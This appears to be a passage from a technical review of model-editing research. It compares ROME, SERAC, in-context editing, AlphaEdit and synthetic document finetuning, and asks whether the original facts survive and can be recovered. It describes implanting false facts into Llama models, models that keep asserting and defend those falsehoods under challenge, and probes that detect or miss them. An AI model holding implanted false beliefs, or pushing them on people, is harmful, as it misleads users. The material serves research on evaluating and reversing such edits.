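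Ma and colleagues also tried to make ROME more robust by adding longer passages and dialogues to the short lead-ins from which it computes the subject's key. This raised accuracy from 55.6% to 71.8% when the prompt followed a related passage, but didn't help when the user raised doubt. Adding role-play lead-ins might help in the same way, but it could also make the model name Trump when it plays the press secretary in 2022.

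A second remedy had the model reduce the prompt to a question about the requested fact, then answer that question. Accuracy when the user expressed doubt rose from 16.9% to 75.5%, although the instructions included a worked example of a doubting user. The same step would remove the date from "It is June 2022. Who is the president of the United States?" A method can therefore score well on robustness by ignoring the framing, but it will answer incorrectly when the framing makes the old answer correct.

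### SERAC depends on a classifier

SERAC gives the new answer only if its scope classifier matches the question to a stored edit. One of Ma and colleagues' edits changes the language of the Dehkhoda Dictionary from Persian to Russian. The classifier matches the prompt "The language of Dehkhoda Dictionary is" to this edit, and a small second model answers "Russian". The fill-in-the-blank version is a long sentence with a gap in the middle, and it describes the language the dictionary "utilizes". If the classifier misses the match, the question goes to the unedited model, which may answer "Persian".

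Ma and colleagues attribute SERAC's fall from 100.0% to 1.4% to its classifier, but missed matches may not fully explain it. KN, a method that edits individual neurons, hardly changed the model's answers in these tests, so its results approximate those of an unedited model. KN gave the old answer to 47.2% of the fill-in-the-blank prompts, but SERAC did so for only 28.6%, so some questions may have reached SERAC's second model, which then gave neither the old answer nor the new one. Researchers could measure how often this happened by logging the classifier's decisions.

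Extra text also weakened SERAC, whose accuracy was 70.9% after a passage about the subject and 42.2% after a passage about something else. A long role-play preamble could have the same effect, and SERAC could then return the old answer, much as SPIKE and GRACE could. If the prompt asks about the press secretary in 2022, though, the old answer is correct, so SERAC would be right only if its classifier failed to match the prompt to the edit. Such a test would measure how the classifier handles role-play, not whether the old fact survived.

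### In-context edits compete with the rest of the prompt

IKE held up best against rewording, presumably because the new fact was in the prompt and the model could apply it however the question was worded. It did worst when the user raised doubt. On zsRE, a second dataset, it also fell from 92.7% on fill-in-the-blank prompts to 7.4% under doubt.

The 49.3% reversion under doubt is weak evidence that the model retrieved the old fact. Ma and colleagues used two doubting prompts and reported one combined figure. The first prompt contains only an objection to the new answer. The second gives the old answer, includes a reply in which the model agrees and apologises, and then repeats the question. If the model always copied the old answer from the second prompt and never gave it after the first, reversion would be about 50%. Separate figures for the two prompts would show whether this happened.

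The loss of the new answer doesn't depend on copying. If the 1.3% averages the two prompts equally, accuracy on each was at most 2.6%. An in-context edit is only text, so later text can override it, and the model's weights still hold the old fact. A prompt with an earlier date should therefore bring back the old answer easily, since the new fact may not have been true then, but no one seems to have measured this.

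### Synthetic documents and belief depth

Slocum and colleagues asked whether a model treats an implanted fact like something it learned in pretraining. They call this belief depth and divide it into three parts:

- Generality: the model uses the fact in tasks and reasoning that don't mention it.
- Robustness: the model keeps to the fact when it examines its own answer or someone challenges it.
- Internal representation: the model's activations for the fact resemble those for true statements.

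They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, into Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. The facts fall into four classes of plausibility:

| Class | Example |
|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ended | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |
| Event before the training data ended | Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air |
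| Egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

The researchers compared SDF with AlphaEdit and with a system prompt. Claude wrote 20 versions of the prompt, each meant to be as convincing as possible, and the researchers kept the best. For AlphaEdit, they split each fact's background story into single-sentence edits.

The generality tests included practical tasks, questions about consequences of the fact and requests for rough numerical estimates. If the edited fact is that cakes bake at 450°F, for example, the model should use that temperature when it writes code for a smart oven. Models edited with SDF or given the fact in a system prompt passed on most facts, while those edited with AlphaEdit mostly failed.

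The comparison puts AlphaEdit at a disadvantage because the method suits short subjects and objects. One implanted fact was that Kansas voters had narrowly approved an amendment removing abortion rights, and it included the vote share, the turnout and the legal consequences. Slocum and colleagues tried making many more edits per claim, but this did not consistently improve performance. Their result shows that AlphaEdit handles connected stories badly, but it might do better at changing only who is president.

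SDF held up better than the system prompt in the robustness tests. The instruction that begins "You were just finetuned on something false" barely affected the SDF models but greatly reduced belief in the prompted models. When asked about the Kansas vote, the SDF model still answered that the amendment had passed, while the prompted and AlphaEdit models correctly answered that voters had defeated it.

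Slocum and colleagues also had Claude argue against the fact for four turns. The SDF models mostly kept asserting the implanted fact and sometimes tried to persuade Claude of it, whereas the prompted models often conceded.

SDF models usually failed to find the error in a text that relied on the edited fact, except when the fact was among the least plausible. The gravity model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text. Changing the framing can therefore expose an old fact even after SDF, at least when the new fact conflicts with much of what the model has learned.

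Longer reasoning made little difference. Slocum and colleagues implanted six facts in Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, and used four methods to vary the length of its reasoning, up to about 1,200 tokens. One method asked for up to 30 steps. None consistently reduced the model's belief in the implanted facts. The model switched between the implanted and original facts during its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. In one example, it mentioned 350°F for cakes, but only as the common advice, and still chose 450°F.

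SDF was also less sensitive to extra text than SERAC. Adding up to ten unrelated clauses to a question didn't weaken the implanted belief, so the length of a role-play preamble alone probably wouldn't either. But belief in the false fact fell substantially when a simulated web search returned a detailed text stating the true one. A text supporting the falsehood persuaded the unedited model about as easily, so an SDF model that returns to the old answer after reading a text that states the true fact may just be trusting the source.

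### What the probes found

Ordinary truth probes classified most facts from both SDF and system prompts as true, and the original facts as false. The prompted models therefore passed the probe test but abandoned the fact when challenged. A probe applied while an instruction is active may detect the effect of the instruction, as it did in the role-play conversations that Lampinen and colleagues studied.

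Slocum and colleagues then made the test stricter. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 facts that they did not edit. They trained a probe to separate true from false statements on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each topic. This adversarial probe still detected most of the implanted falsehoods, but it missed all the false events dated after the training data ended and three of the five false events dated before then.

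The probe's success doesn't prove the model disbelieved the other facts. When Slocum and colleagues broke the probe's direction into simpler features, some responded to how normal a text seemed, and the synthetic documents contained words of surprise more often than ordinary web pages do. Other features responded to hypothetical scenarios, which suggests the model may represent some implanted facts partly as suppositions. If so, a prompt that begins "Suppose" might affect those facts differently from facts the model learned in pretraining.

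A real update resembles the events that the probe missed, because it is plausible and doesn't contradict the old fact, which the documents can describe as history. SDF should therefore suit updates better than these tests of false facts suggest. However, Slocum and colleagues' published tests don't appear to include questions about an earlier date.

### Pretending that a fact is true

Slocum and colleagues also ran two experiments closer to role-play, in which they told an unedited model to pretend that a false fact was true. In the first, it behaved much like a model that believed the fact on open and multiple-choice questions, but less so when they also told it to scrutinise its reasoning. The second put the model in situations where a false answer would cause real harm. On the subtle falsehoods and the events from before the training data ended, the pretending model gave up the false fact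 far more often than the SDF model did.

The harm test could also help interpret an old answer given in character. Suppose an edited model names Biden while playing a present-day schoolteacher. The experimenter could give the teacher an urgent letter that must reach the current president and ask whom to address it to. If the model switched to "Trump", its first answer probably reflected only the character's outdated belief.

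In the second experiment, Slocum and colleagues finetuned a model on conversations with a system prompt that listed false facts, labelled them as false and told the model to pretend they were true. Once they removed the system prompt, the model no longer believed the facts. Labels alone didn't prevent belief, since models trained on documents marked as synthetic and false still came to believe all but the egregious claims. The researchers suggest that the instruction to pretend made the training change a part of the model that handles role-play, rather than its ordinary beliefs.

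The finding supports the idea that an edit can attach to a role instead of changing what the model treats as true. A follow-up experiment could restore the system prompt, or assign a different character, to test whether the false facts return.

### Recovering the old answer without a revealing prompt

Researchers can also look for the old fact by undoing the edit. In *How to Make LLMs Forget*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained "reversal tokens" to undo in-context edits whose prompt the user can't see or remove. These tokens are vectors inserted between the editing prompt and the question, and they needn't correspond to real words.

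Let Pₒ be the model's distribution over the next token for the question alone, Pᵣ the distribution when the editing prompt and the reversal tokens come first, and Pₙ the distribution when only the reversal tokens do. Training minimises:

L = KL(Pᵣ‖Pₒ) + KL(Pₙ‖Pₒ)

KL measures how far one distribution is from another. The first term makes the model answer as if the editing prompt weren't there, and the second stops the reversal tokens from changing its answers when there is no edit.

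On Llama-3.1-8B, the edited model's first token matched the original model's in only 0.6% of cases. Adding one reversal token raised this to 82.4%, and adding ten raised it to 84.4%. GPT-J gave similar results. The recovery isn't surprising, because the weights had not changed. The search for ordinary tokens with the same effect is more informative, because Youssef and colleagues found none in Llama's vocabulary that recovered more than 1% of the answers. The beginning-of-text token did work on the two older models they tried, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, probably because it marks the start of a new text.

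Recovering an answer from edited weights is harder, because the original matrix is gone. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, used singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple terms in order of size:

W′ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, where σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …

Here W′ is the edited matrix, the σ values are the sizes of the terms, and the u and v vectors give their directions. ROME's change to the matrix is a single term of this kind. If it is large, it should appear among the first few terms, and removing those should undo the edit even if the experimenter doesn't know which fact changed.

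In GPT-2 XL, the first term was almost identical in direction to ROME's change (a cosine similarity of 0.98), and removing it alone restored 87.1% of the original outputs. In Llama-3-8B, the similarity was only 0.20, and removing one term restored 5.5%. The best results came from removing 10 to 15 terms:

| Model | Original output restored | New answer still given |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 94.5% | 1.3% |
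| GPT-J | 80.0% | 2.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 80.0% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.9% | 27.4% |

These figures use the best settings for each model, but removing 15 terms from all four gives nearly the same figures, so choosing the best settings hardly inflates them. Youssef and colleagues report that the approach also works for other editing methods, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit.

Both reversal studies score only the first token and compare it with the model's original output, whether or not that output was right. Their results show that the information needed for the old answer is usually still in the model, but not how often a role-play or earlier-date prompt would elicit it. Someone who can train new vectors or alter the weights may be able to recover a fact that no ordinary prompt elicits.

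The table shows what these results imply for each method. The first row omits earlier dates because ordinary ROME and MEMIT edits usually override the old answer for past dates too.

| Method | Where the old fact remains | What should expose it | Measured or inferred? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, MEMIT, AlphaEdit | In the edited weights, beneath the added change | A framing that omits the subject's name or adds related text | Measured for pronouns and related text under ROME and MEMIT; inferred for roles and hypotheticals |
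| SERAC | In the unedited model | Any framing that makes the classifier miss the edit | Measured for rewording and added text; inferred for roles, hypotheticals and dates |
| In-context editing | In the unchanged weights | A challenge to the new fact, or an earlier date | Measured for challenges, though one prompt supplied the old answer; inferred for dates |
| SDF | In what the model learned in pretraining, sometimes as a common opinion | A request to criticise the new fact if it is implausible, or an earlier date if the documents describe the old fact as history | Measured for criticism; inferred for dates |
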